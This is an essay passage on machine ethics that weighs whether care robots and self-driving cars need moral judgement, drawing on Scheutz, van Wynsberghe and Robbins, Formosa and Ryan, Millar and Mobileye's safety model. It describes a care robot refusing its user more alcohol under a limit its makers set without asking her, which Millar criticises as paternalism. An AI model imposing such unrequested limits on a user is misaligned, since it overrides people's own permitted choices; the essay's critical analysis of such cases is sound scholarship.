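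Exceptions are harder to design for. A robot that normally stays out of occupied bathrooms should go in if the person inside has fallen, unless a nurse is already there. Designers can easily add an exception if they have thought of it and the robot can detect when it applies. But even a billion combinations of listed features leave out any feature nobody listed. Such features cause problems in open surroundings, and working through the combinations faster would not reveal them.

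Rules can also conflict. Suppose the robot must remind patients when a tablet is due but must not wake anyone who is asleep. With the 20 features above, both rules apply in a quarter of the situations, or 262,144. Designers could settle all of these by deciding that sleep comes first. That would be right for a vitamin pill but wrong for a heart drug that the patient must take on time, so the priority needs an exception too. Twenty rules make 190 pairs that might conflict, and 30 make 435. Engineers could check that many pairs by hand, but they could easily miss a pair that conflicts only in rare circumstances. They would also have to decide, for each pair, whether the same rule should always win. The argument from complexity is therefore strongest where the right priority changes with the circumstances, however many situations there are.

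### A patient in pain

Scheutz describes such a conflict. A robot looks after a largely immobile patient in her own home. It prepares her food, feeds her, makes sure she takes her medicine and alerts a remote health-care supervisor if she gets worse. It has to keep her pain as low as possible and consult the supervisor before giving her any medication.

One morning, the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot detects this from her face and offers to help her find a more comfortable position, but she asks for pain medication instead. Scheutz stipulates that the medication is appropriate and would have no medical side effects, and that the robot has this information. The robot repeatedly tries and fails to reach the supervisor, perhaps because the wireless connection is down. It must either break the rule about consulting the supervisor or let her suffer needlessly.

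Each of the robot's rules is sensible, but a network fault is enough to make them conflict. Scheutz thinks a human carer's choice would probably depend on how bad the pain was, how much empathy the carer felt, and whether the carer was willing to ignore strict orders and could justify this to the supervisor afterwards.

### Scheutz's repairs

Before he presents this case, Scheutz considers how engineers might repair an ordinary robot's decision rules so that it behaves acceptably. He states the repairs in general terms, but the patient in pain is a good test of them. He starts with a rule for doing action A in situation S:

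`in S do A`

Here S is a patient in pain who asks for medication, and A is giving it to her. Without the supervisor's approval A is impermissible, so the engineers make a list of impermissible actions, ImpAct, and have the robot check it before acting:

`in S ∧ A ∉ ImpAct do A`

Scheutz adds that the list could differ between situations. It would have to in this case, since giving the same medication is fine once the supervisor agrees. Without that agreement, the robot withholds the medication, but the rule does not require it to do anything else, so it waits while the patient suffers.

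The engineers can respond by adding "no action" to ImpAct, which forces the robot to do something else. But that action might also be impermissible, or it might be useless. For example, the robot could repeatedly straighten the patient's pillow, which would count as doing something but leave her in just as much pain.

Next, the engineers have the robot collect all the permissible actions and choose the best:

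`PermAct_S = {A | applicable(A, S) ∧ A ∉ ImpAct}`

`in S do the best A in PermAct_S`

An action is applicable if the robot's ordinary decision-making treats it as an option. The best action is the one with the highest utility, a numerical measure of how well an action serves the robot's goals. The robot might now help the patient to turn over and then try the supervisor again. This is quite sensible, and for many robots the engineers could stop here.

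The repair fails if no action is permissible. Suppose the engineers, wanting to prevent the pillow incident, also forbid any action that leaves a patient in severe pain when relief is available. Turning her over, calling again and waiting are now impermissible, and giving the medication already was, so PermAct_S is empty. The rule produces no action and the robot does nothing, although the engineers have forbidden that too.

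Designers could have the robot fall back on whichever action has the highest utility, permissible or not. But ordinary utility doesn't measure how wrong an action is. If it counts battery power and completed chores, waiting may score highest because it uses little power. The fallback also makes every forbidden action available again, including the worst ones. Scheutz cites the dictum that "rights trump utility" and argues that a robot must never treat killing someone as one more option to score.

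The last repair adds moral penalties to the calculation. Suppose that giving the medication without approval has a penalty of 6 and leaving the patient in pain has a penalty of 8. Fetching the medication also uses 1 unit of battery power and time, while waiting uses none. The total is 7 for giving the medication and 8 for waiting, so the robot gives her the medication. If the medication is on another floor and fetching it uses 3 units, the totals are 9 and 8, and the robot leaves her in pain to save battery power and time.

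Scheutz has a similar example, in which a robot can carry a severely wounded person to hospital or call for help and wait. With the same moral costs, the robot carries the person under one set of energy costs and waits under another. It seems obvious that energy shouldn't decide between them. The engineers could multiply all the moral costs by a thousand, but then even a trivial one, such as briefly disturbing a visitor, would outweigh any amount of useful work, and the robot would hardly ever make its rounds. Scheutz suspects that the right way to combine the two kinds of cost depends on how morally serious the situation is, but the engineers added moral costs so that the robot could take that seriousness into account.

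The robot may also not know how much harm an action will do, and deciding whether to find out can itself be a moral decision. Scheutz imagines a military transport vehicle carrying wounded people. Before trying to rescue a soldier behind enemy lines, it could take a detour to see how strong the enemy is, but this would endanger its passengers. The calculation may also take too long in an emergency, and engineers can do it beforehand only if the robot operates in a limited domain.

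Scheutz concludes that simple fixes are not enough and that robots need to reason with explicit representations of obligations, norms and values, which would make them explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense. His sequence supports a slightly different conclusion, that engineers trying to repair a constraint can end up building a simple form of moral decision-making. A robot that rates how morally bad each option is and weighs those ratings already represents moral considerations, so by the Andersons' test it is arguably an explicit ethical agent.

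They would not have had to go that far if one acceptable action had always been available. With the corridor shield, the robot can always brake, and nobody objects to that. In the case of the patient in pain, the robot has no equivalent, because waiting is itself a wrong. So we can ask of any robot whether its designers can give it an action that will be morally acceptable whenever its other options run out.

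A fixed rule could perhaps resolve Scheutz's own example with no moral reasoning by the robot. The supervisor could approve a single dose in advance, for use if the patient is in severe pain and three calls have failed, and the robot could keep a record for the supervisor to check later. Hospitals do something similar with standing orders, which let nurses give certain drugs without asking a doctor each time.

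Scheutz's argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the medication is harmless. A rule about consulting a supervisor exists largely because the robot's information may be wrong. For instance, a relative might have given the patient a dose during the night without recording it. If the robot may skip the call whenever its information indicates that a drug is safe, the rule gives no protection when that information is wrong. Even a robot with excellent moral reasoning could then give an overdose.

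But the standing order deals with only one conflict. The patient might vomit up the first dose and ask for another, and the designers would need to have anticipated that too. *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) describes a first attempt at a more general solution, a system that detects some norm violations and consults an ethical reasoner when every option violates a norm. The system also records its actions so that it can justify its choice.

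Scheutz believes that conflicts like this could arise almost anywhere, because any everyday decision can leave only options that might harm somebody. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this would make far too many machines candidates for moral reasoning. Industrial robots have seriously injured and killed people. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, an internet-connected fridge or kettle can cause it too, but nobody thinks these appliances should reason about ethics.

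They are right that the potential for harm is too broad a test. But Scheutz's care robot, unlike a kettle, has two possible courses of action. There is a moral objection to each, and the better choice depends on facts about the patient that morning.

### Unpredictable moves in Go

The board game Go is a useful test of the argument from complexity, because programs can play it brilliantly in ways that nobody foresees. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn uses it to answer the objection that a robot's designers, rather than the robot, make its moral decisions. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo trained on human games and beat some of the world's best professionals. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself, and MuZero learned several board games without being given the rules. The programmers gave these systems procedures for making decisions but could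 not anticipate every move. Misselhorn argues that because humans cannot fully predict or control such a system, it is reasonable to call it an agent.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that AlphaGo's designers may have no idea what it will do next, but they see no moral problem in this, because the program can only play Go. They argue that the case for moral competence rests not only on robots being complex but also on the assumption that we ought to put them where their unpredictability could cause problems for people. We can often avoid that by restricting where they operate.

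Both points can be correct. Misselhorn asks who chooses the move, while van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether the choice requires moral competence. A Go program can only pass or place a stone on one of at most 361 points, and none of these moves can injure anyone. Its designers can't predict its move, but they know the worst outcome is that it loses. If they gave it a robot arm to place the stones, the arm might hit a child who reached across the board. They could prevent injuries with a weak motor and a soft gripper, without knowing where the next stone would go.

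A home robot that takes spoken instructions is much harder to restrict in this way. Some things it can do in a kitchen are always harmless and some are always dangerous, but many are acceptable or not depending on who asked and why. Its makers could limit it to the jobs that are always harmless, but it would then lose much of what makes a general-purpose robot worth buying.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also consider the reply that people are unpredictable too, yet we still give them moral roles. They answer that society imprisons people who violate its most serious values, and that most of us assume a random stranger won't hurt us on purpose. This answer gives some support to the other side, since we accept not knowing what strangers will do partly because we expect them to recognise that hurting us would be wrong, and prison matters mainly for those who don't.

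If a robot's behaviour is unpredictable, its makers cannot approve or forbid each possible action in advance, so they have to constrain outcomes instead. This is enough if they can describe the unacceptable outcomes in terms the robot can detect, and if the robot always has an acceptable action left. When acceptability depends on something like consent, as with the tablets in the tea, constraints on outcomes are not enough, because the same physical outcome can be right in one case and wrong in another.

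Moral judgement would not make a robot more predictable. If a robot weighs each patient's refusal against the harm of a missed dose, its behaviour will be harder to foresee than if it always calls a nurse. Someone who worries mainly about unpredictability therefore has a reason to prefer the fixed rule. But a predictable robot can still behave badly. With only the first of Scheutz's repairs, the care robot is completely predictable, but it will withhold the medication and leave the patient in pain whenever the connection fails.

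## Can safe design, a narrower job or a human supervisor take the place of moral judgement?

If a care robot leaves its patient in pain whenever it loses its connection to a nurse, its makers need to change it, but they don't have to give it moral judgement. They could take medication out of its job, for example, or give it a second way to reach a nurse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think engineers can handle such problems by making robots safe and restricting where they work. They argue that machine ethicists have yet to give a good reason for building moral judgement into robots.

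### Moral settings and moral roles

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a delegated moral role, in which the machine settles a moral question instead of a person. A heart monitor in intensive care works among people who may die, but it only measures heartbeats and sounds an alarm, and the staff decide what to do. A therapy dog in a home for elderly people could hurt somebody, so its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

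Their main example is Corti, software that listens to emergency phone calls. It checks the caller's breathing and speech for patterns associated with heart attacks and shows the result to the operator, who decides how to respond.

Corti is a harder case than the heart monitor. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 callers are having a heart attack. Such software might flag 9 of them and 90 other callers if its threshold is low, or 7 of them and 20 others if it is high. Somebody has to decide whether finding two more heart attacks is worth 70 more false alarms. If the makers or the ambulance service decide this beforehand, the software still has no moral role. But an operator who finds that the software is usually right may start to follow it automatically, and then she officially makes the decision but no longer judges each call herself.

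*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies to the critique from several machine ethicists. One of them, Fabio Fossa, points out that Corti does only part of an ambulance operator's job. A system that did the whole job would take over the operator's moral role too. Fossa proposes a general test: if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, then a machine that does the whole task has a moral role.

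This test is too broad, because a bank clerk who hands out money needs to be honest, while a cash machine does the same task without moral judgement. But Fossa is right that the answer depends on how much of a job the machine takes over. A robot that carries meals to patients has no moral role if a nurse deals with anyone who refuses to eat. If the hospital removes the nurse, the robot may take on a moral role even if its software stays the same.

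Adam Poulsen, by contrast, thinks residents would be better off if a therapy dog could understand what each of them valued and act accordingly. He thinks the same of a care robot that could tell when someone needed company. This is a reason to want moral judgement in a care robot, but it doesn't show that a robot without it would be unacceptable.

### Are moral machines inevitable?

Some machine ethicists argue that robots will inevitably need to be able to make moral decisions, because they are bound to enter hospitals, care homes and armies, where they will face such decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will work in these places but deny that they must therefore be able to make moral decisions. They argue that a robot without a moral role no more needs that ability than a hospital's coffee machine does, and that a robot has a moral role only if somebody chooses to give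 it one, which they could choose not to do.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built experimental ethical robots, agrees with them on this point. Susan and Michael Anderson reply that they never meant that machines would make every moral decision, and they want people to decide where the ethics is in dispute. They consider the need for machine ethics inevitable, because companies are already developing autonomous machines whose actions matter morally. Erica Neely, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, expects people to keep building more general machines out of curiosity, whether or not it is a good idea.

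The critics are more convincing on whether inevitability would justify building moral machines. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, compare these machines with landmines, whose existence doesn't oblige anyone to lay them or invent better ones. Even Formosa and Ryan concede that inevitability is not a reason in favour of an outcome. Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, a review of the debate, add that laws and public resistance can change the course of a technology.

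The argument has held up better as a prediction. Companies have begun to place robots that take spoken requests in people's homes, probably without settling every moral question first. Legislators set speed limits but also require seat belts, expecting that some drivers will speed. Similarly, someone could oppose giving robots moral roles and still want researchers to study how a robot should behave if it ends up in one.

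### Is ethics being reduced to safety?

Scheutz argued that building morally competent robots is the only way to minimise the harm robots do to people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers have always had other ways. They put a sensor in a lift door so that it doesn't close on anyone, and a guard over the blades of a lawn mower. People also restrict where they use dangerous machines, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries.

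Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that if machine ethicists aim only to prevent harm, they are working on safety and have reduced ethics to it. Ethics also deals with rights, freedom and different ideas of a good life. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think that calling a robot "moral" is itself harmful, because it encourages people to believe that the robot cares about them, which may help the manufacturer sell it. They say machine ethicists should therefore explain what makes their robots moral as well as safe, or call them safe robots.

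The Andersons answer that ethics means taking the best available action, which can involve causing some harm. A robot looking after a young child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a speeding car. They agree with the critics that deceiving vulnerable people about a robot's feelings is wrong. Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, considers the dispute mostly semantic, since the robot may do the same thing whichever word we use. But the word could matter a lot to someone deciding whether to leave an elderly parent alone with the robot.

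Poulsen wants robots to be both safe and ethical, with safety always taking priority. He describes an autonomous wheelchair that stops when its sensors detect something close ahead. If the user gets impatient, the wheelchair lets him steer and set the speed, but takes back control if he is about to hit someone. Poulsen calls letting the user steer an ethical decision. But a joystick and a safety filter would be enough for the wheelchair he describes, because it never has to weigh the user's freedom against safety.

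A robot that always put physical safety first would also act wrongly in other cases. For example, it would keep pressing a patient to take her tablets even if she clearly understood the risk and refused.

### Other reasons for building them

Another argument for moral machines is that people would trust them more. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find it inconsistent to argue both that robots need moral judgement because they are unpredictable and that the public should trust them. Formosa and Ryan reply that trust can rest on predictability, as when we trust a car to start, or on understanding someone's reasons, as when we trust a friend. A weapon that holds its fire when it detects a child is less predictable than a simple bomb, but people can understand why it held its fire. Formosa and Ryan conclude that moral judgement could raise or lower trust, depending on how people design and use the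 robot.

Some machine ethicists hope that robots will reason better than people, because robots don't get tired or favour their friends. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that consistency helps only if we already know the right answers, and that good moral judgement may need emotions. Formosa and Ryan think a machine could do better even without any agreed moral truth, because it could consider moral reasons in an emergency that leaves a person time only for instinct. Sison and Redín see no evidence that moral machines would reason better, and the argument depends on such evidence.

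Building moral machines might also teach us about morality. The Andersons say that their medical program found a principle in experts' judgements that nobody had stated before. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that programs based on ethical theories can reveal much about how people reason, because emotion and circumstances affect people so strongly. Even if the Andersons are right, researchers can learn such things in a laboratory, so this is not a reason to sell the machines.

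### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would let academics continue their research but want a moratorium on selling "robots claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". They say the moratorium would protect users and everyone else while the questions remain open.

Winfield thought this premature in 2019. The only explicit ethical agents he knew of were a few laboratory prototypes, and nobody had started to develop them commercially. If they ever became practical, he would want a public consultation, followed by stricter regulation than for ordinary robots.

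The moratorium's wording also leaves unclear whether it covers only what companies claim or what robots can do. If it covers only claims, a manufacturer could remove the word "ethical" from its brochure and sell the same robot. Rules on advertising and labelling would deal with false claims more directly, and would still let an adult who understood the product buy it. If it covers what robots can do, regulators would need a way to tell moral reasoning from sophisticated safety software, and the two sides disagree about how to distinguish them.

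A ban on moral reasoning could also make a machine worse at filling a moral role. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has had a few drinks at home and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser stops it from starting. They use the case to show how hard it is to define misuse. Formosa and Ryan ask why a car that cannot consider her danger would be better than one that can.

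A car that could take the violence into account would have to find out about it, and any drunk driver could claim to be in danger. An emergency button that started the car and alerted the police might work better than either a car that considers the violence or one that doesn't. Without such a button, the woman's problem is that her car can stop her from driving, and a moratorium on moral reasoning would not change that.

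### Formosa and Ryan's test

Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe. They reject the choice between safe machines and moral ones, because they think some machines need to be both. They suggest that a machine may need moral judgement in three kinds of case:

- *Inaction would allow harm.* A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't try to rescue someone who falls in either.
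- *One person's safety competes with another's.* A robotic triage nurse may have to distribute medicine when there is too little for everyone who needs it.
- *Safety conflicts with another value.* A patient may refuse medicine that would help her, so that her health conflicts with her right to decide about her own life.

They add that the machine needs moral judgement only if handing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate.

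Sison and Redín reply that engineers can add safety rules or build a separate rescue robot to prevent drownings. They argue that the other two kinds of case arise only if people allow them to. Legislators could require a person to be involved in every such decision, just as they forbid selling guns to minors. People may be slower than machines, but they can take responsibility for what they decide.

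The rescue robot is a weak answer, because it would also have to choose whom to save if two people fell in. The legal answer is stronger, because nothing forces a hospital to let a robot distribute scarce medicine. But a law that requires a person to decide helps patients only if someone is available, and Sison and Redín say little about the cost of providing that person.

Sison and Redín also have a deeper objection, based on Aristotle's distinction between *poiesis*, making something, and *praxis*, acting well. We judge making by its product, whereas acting well is part of the agent's own good life. A robot can choose the means to an end that its programmers gave it, but it doesn't choose the end, so they deny that it acts morally at all. This is a serious objection to calling a robot a full moral agent, but it has less force if the robot only has to recognise moral considerations and respond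 to them, since a patient may benefit from the response whether or not it counts as moral action.

Sison and Redín's more practical point is that moral agency covers every area of life. A robot that understood only medication might respect a woman's refusal to take her tablets but miss that she is refusing because she thinks her nephew has tampered with them.

The three kinds of case also include some machines that need no moral judgement. An automatic defibrillator's inaction would allow harm, because someone whose heart has stopped may die before help arrives, and there is no time to consult anyone. But a simple rule is enough, because giving a shock when it detects a treatable heart rhythm is almost always right. Formosa and Ryan say only that machines "may" need moral judgement in these cases. A reasonable further condition is that the right response must depend on facts that a simple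 rule can't capture.

### A narrower job

Robbins has since developed the idea of restricting a machine's surroundings, which he calls *envelopment*. Formosa and Ryan give the example of a dishwasher, which washes dishes inside a box. Unlike a dishwasher, a humanoid robot doing the same job at a sink could hit someone with its elbow. The makers of an artificial intelligence system need to know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries to envelop it.

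A care home could envelop medication in the same way, with a locked dispenser by the bed. The dispenser releases a tablet at the right time, beeps, and messages a nurse if the tablet is still there after an hour. It can't crush tablets into a patient's tea, but it also can't fetch water for a patient who is too weak to get up, or detect that she is lying on the floor.

Formosa and Ryan object that narrowing a machine's job can have a moral drawback, because people lose the good the machine would have done outside that job. The Andersons argue similarly that, because there are too few carers, it is better to build a robot that helps someone stay at home than to leave that person without help, provided the robot behaves ethically. But the shortage results partly from decisions about pay and staffing, so a government could also respond by hiring more carers.

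Amanda Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, favours keeping robots out of situations that demand moral competence. In Reiter and colleagues' summary of her 2017 paper, she argues that machines do not care about human lives and only decide as if they did, and that the people who build and train them cannot pass their responsibility on to the machine. Of the ten recent papers in the review, only hers and the one by van Wynsberghe and Robbins clearly oppose moral machines, and only the one by Formosa and Ryan openly supports them. One reviewer chose the papers by following citations, so they are at best a rough guide to opinion.

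Sharkey's advice is easiest to follow when the tasks that need moral competence can be separated from the rest of the job. A hospital can let a robot move laundry and leave every conversation with patients to the nurses. The advice is harder to follow in home care, where a request for a glass of wine can turn into a moral problem. Even among machine ethicists, Alejandro Rosas thought the healthcare robots of 2019 could manage with rules their programmers had derived from ethical principles. But he expected a robot would need some moral reasoning if it was supposed to make patients feel cared for.

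A narrow job may not stay narrow if the robot keeps learning. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) discuss robots whose overall task is to learn as much as possible and which set some of their own goals. They think such robots leave too many unknowns for value-sensitive design to work. They also doubt that anyone can build artificial moral agents, but by this they mean beings that choose to follow moral standards, which is more than this debate requires.

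Van Lier and colleagues suggest aiming for a level of harm that society can accept. Playground builders know that children will fall, so they limit the height of the climbing frame and put something soft underneath. For a learning robot, the remaining risk should be limited and justified, and people should be able to revise their assessment of it. This might mean a weaker motor or a slower arm, which would soften a collision but would not help a patient whose refusal the robot had ignored.

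### A human supervisor

Engineers describe a supervisor's position by its relation to the robot's control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person *in the loop*, the robot proposes an action and waits for approval. With a person *on the loop*, it acts unless she stops it. With people *out of the loop*, it acts and no one can intervene. If a patient refuses a tablet, a robot with a nurse in the loop asks her what to do. With a nurse on the loop, it tells her that it will offer the tablet again in an hour, and does so unless she objects. The robot has then made the decision, and a nurse who was busy may never have considered it.

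Time limits what a human supervisor can do. If each robot refers one decision to her every ten minutes and each decision takes her two minutes, she can supervise at most five robots, with no breaks. Twenty robots would keep four people fully occupied, and some patients would still have to wait because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. Waiting is usually acceptable when a patient has refused a tablet, but not when a patient is falling. Byford notes that in some fields, such as automated share trading, people cannot react fast enough to make a considered decision.

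Attention is the main problem for a person on the loop. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. The problem gets worse as robots make fewer mistakes. If a robot makes 200 decisions in a shift and two are wrong, a supervisor who approves everything unread will be right 99 per cent of the time. Unless someone complains, she may never learn which two she should have stopped.

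A supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the robot. Suppose a robot misjudges 5 patients in every 100. If a nurse can look at the patients herself and catches four of the five mistakes, only one gets through. If she sees only the robot's summary, which describes a patient in pain as comfortable, she can't catch any of them. The remote supervisor in Scheutz's example would have this problem if her only information about the patient's pain was the robot's reading of the patient's face. A video link and a separate record of medication would help.

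The robot also has to know when to ask. Sometimes a simple trigger is enough, such as a patient saying no to a tablet. But a patient who goes silent and stiff while a robot undresses her may be refusing too, and a robot that doesn't recognise this won't call anyone. A supervisor can therefore relieve a robot of weighing moral considerations without relieving it of the need to recognise them. Fossa mentions the option of making robots freeze whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation. He objects that few people would want such a robot, and it too would have to recognise those situations.

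Finally, someone has to decide which person is in charge. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots*, Jason Millar describes Jane, a patient with an implanted defibrillator who is dying of cancer. She asks her doctors to switch the device off so that it won't give her painful shocks as she dies. The physician who oversees it refuses because he regards this as a form of assisted suicide. Jane can't get the device to do what she wants, even though a person is supervising it.

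### Millar's tool for design teams

Millar's tool is meant to help designers decide who should settle a moral question that a robot will face. He demonstrates it with the case of Mia, a 43-year-old woman with alcoholism who lives alone and has broken her pelvis and an arm in a fall. She rents a care robot, C-bot, so that she can leave hospital early. It cleans, helps her wash and dress, and fetches meals and drinks. Within a week she is asking for more and more alcohol. One afternoon the robot calculates that she has passed its programmed limit and refuses to bring her any more.

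The makers may have had good reasons for the limit, since Mia could fall again and they could be liable. Millar objects that they treated her paternalistically by deciding what was best for her without asking her. Doctors commonly did the same to their patients until well into the twentieth century, but medicine has since rejected the practice. Millar sees little reason to let designers bring it back through a robot.

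He accepts some paternalism. Once a patient has agreed to a course of intensive care, the nurse is free to choose among the usual drugs, but the staff must ask for consent again if the course of treatment changes.

The tool is a form in twelve parts. The design team describes the robot, the user and the feature in question, which here is the software that controls how much alcohol, tobacco and medication the robot hands out. The team then lists the makers' reasons for limiting the user's choice, the harms and benefits to her, and the interests of other people. Next, the team imagines a person doing the robot's job and writes down how much freedom that person would normally leave the user. It then considers four possible designs:

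1. The makers or outside experts set the robot's behaviour and tell the user little about it.
2. They set the behaviour but explain it to the user in detail.
3. The user gets a detailed explanation and sets the behaviour in consultation with experts.
4. The user gets a detailed explanation and can set or override the behaviour alone.

Millar accepts only the last two for Mia. Refusing her alcohol causes her distress and could bring on withdrawal symptoms, and a home nurse would advise her to drink less but would not ration her alcohol. He does allow one safeguard. Without her injury, Mia could eventually get too drunk at home to walk to the kitchen, so the robot could ask her to perform a task about as difficult as that walk and refuse to bring more alcohol if she failed.

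How strict a limit the team can justify depends largely on which person it compares the robot with. According to Millar's form, a personal caregiver will not generally restrict someone's choices, while a nurse will go along with a request only if it doesn't do more harm than good. He prefers the caregiver comparison because Mia is at home. A team that thought of C-bot as a nurse could use the same form to justify a stricter limit.

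Millar also treats Mia's request as her own free choice, which is debatable in someone with an addiction. She might set a limit on Monday while sober, then demand on Friday that the robot ignore it. A limit she can override alone will hardly restrain her. If she can't override it, the robot is enforcing one of her decisions against another, and its makers have to decide which one it should follow.

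Even so, the tool adds a useful option alongside safer design, a narrower job and a supervisor. The person a decision affects can sometimes make it in advance, so the robot only has to follow her instructions. This works for questions the designers can foresee and explain to her. Millar says designers still need to test the tool in practice, and offers Mia's form as an illustration.

Millar also disagrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins about who should do this work. In an earlier paper, they argued that engineers with a little training can't replace an ethicist on the design team. He would have ethicists train designers to handle common cases and leave the hardest ones to the ethicists, as some hospitals do with their staff.

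### Applying the test to five machines

The table applies Formosa and Ryan's test, including its proviso about handing the decision to a person. They themselves discuss the toaster, the triage robot and care robots.

| Machine | Which kinds of case arise? | Could a person decide instead? | Does it need moral judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | None | No moral decision arises in use | No |
| Ward heart monitor | Inaction could allow harm | Yes, staff respond to the alarm | No |
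| Robot vacuum cleaner | Occasionally a conflict between cleaning and sparing an animal | Yes, the owner can choose its settings beforehand | No, but disputed: Scheutz's broad idea of a morally charged situation would include it |
| Triage robot | Patients' safety competes | Usually, if staff are present | Disputed: yes for Formosa and Ryan, no for Sison and Redín |
| Home care robot | All three | Often, but not in a sudden emergency or when the connection fails | Disputed: eventually yes for Formosa and Ryan, no for van Wynsberghe and Robbins |

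Formosa and Ryan's verdict on the triage robot is doubtful even by their own test. Deciding who gets a scarce medicine often takes minutes or hours, which leaves time to ask a doctor. Reiter and colleagues mention systems that already help nurses judge how urgent a patient's condition is, and these can work like Corti, with the nurse making the decision. The case for a robot that decides alone is stronger after a disaster, when hundreds of injured people arrive at once and too few staff are available to assess them.

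The case for moral judgement is stronger for the home care robot, because it may be the only help in the house. If its job is to bring meals and call a nurse about everything else, a narrow design and a good connection may be enough. If it also gives medication and helps someone to wash, that person will sometimes refuse, and the robot will have to recognise the refusal and sometimes respond before anyone answers its call.

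The proviso has a weakness that affects both robots. Formosa and Ryan count a decision as the machine's if handing it to a person would be "too inefficient", and efficiency depends partly on what the owner is willing to pay. A hospital with three nurses on at night can easily hand a robot's decisions to one of them. If it cuts the night shift to one nurse, the same robot may count as needing moral judgement, even though the hospital could avoid this by keeping the other two nurses.

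## Do self-driving cars have to make moral decisions?

People who think machines need moral judgement often give the example of a self-driving car that cannot stop in time, so its software has to choose whom to hit. This is a version of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot posed in 1967. In her version, a runaway tram will kill five people unless its driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for training cars to make such choices, describes every imminent collision at a junction as a trolley problem of some kind.

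### How much time is there?

Under Formosa and Ryan's test, a machine needs moral judgement only when handing the decision to a person won't work. A handover usually fails in a crash because there is too little time. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 2 seconds and 14 metres. In a 2017 driving simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency, and the participants took about 2 to 26 seconds. People respond faster when the request is urgent, but they usually need a few seconds, and by then the car has either stopped or hit something.

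Regulators allow for this delay. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane while a driver stays ready to take over, known as Level 3 automation. After asking the driver to take over, such a car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 50 km/h it travels 139 metres in that time. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that a request made moments before a collision serves no purpose. In an emergency, a Level 3 car must therefore respond without the driver's help, just like a Level 4 car, which needs no driver within the conditions it was built for.

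A self-driving car has to act without human help in the last two seconds before a crash. But its makers had years to decide what it should do then, and they may have left it no moral decision to make.

### A formula for keeping a safe distance

Engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of design constraints called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) promise that a car will never cause an accident. They don't promise that it will never be in one, because a car with others on every side can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. They base their promise on the legal duty to take reasonable care. The car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where it can't see far, and it must avoid an accident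 if it can do so without causing another.

The engineers turn each of these rules into mathematics. For the first rule, they calculate the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

`gap = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c))`

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst behaviour the rules allow, in which the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, c, and the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate, a, until it responds, then brakes at the minimum permitted rate, b.

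Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s and the response time is half a second. The rear car accelerates at a = 2 m/s² until it responds, then brakes at b = 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at c = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.75 metres before it responds, reaching 16 m/s, and needs another 32 metres to stop. The front car stops in 14.1 metres, so the gap must be at least 25.7 metres.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to respond within the response time and then brake at rate b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than c. Like the corridor shield's guarantee, the proof holds however the rest of the software chooses its manoeuvres. The car can also work out a limit for each nearby vehicle and obey the strictest.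 *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies parts of the model, including the rules for cars that meet head-on in the same lane.

The rule about avoiding accidents also covers crash dilemmas. A car may swerve away from danger only if it stays within its limits towards everyone else, so it may not escape one collision by causing another. If it can't do that, it brakes. A car that follows these rules never compares victims, because its makers have already decided that it must not move danger from one person to another.

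They also made a less obvious moral choice when they set the value of c. If they assume that the front car could stop instantly, the safe gap grows to 39.75 metres. With cars 4.5 metres long, this cuts a lane's capacity from about 1,790 cars an hour to about 1,220. But if they keep the smaller gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², a rear car that does only the minimum will hit it at about 17 km/h. The value of c determines how much danger people accept in exchange for shorter journeys. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this trade-off and want regulators to set the values.

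### Sharing out the risk

A car that keeps all these distances can still choose between many paths, some more dangerous for a cyclist and others more dangerous for the car's own passengers. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) describes software that compares these risks explicitly.

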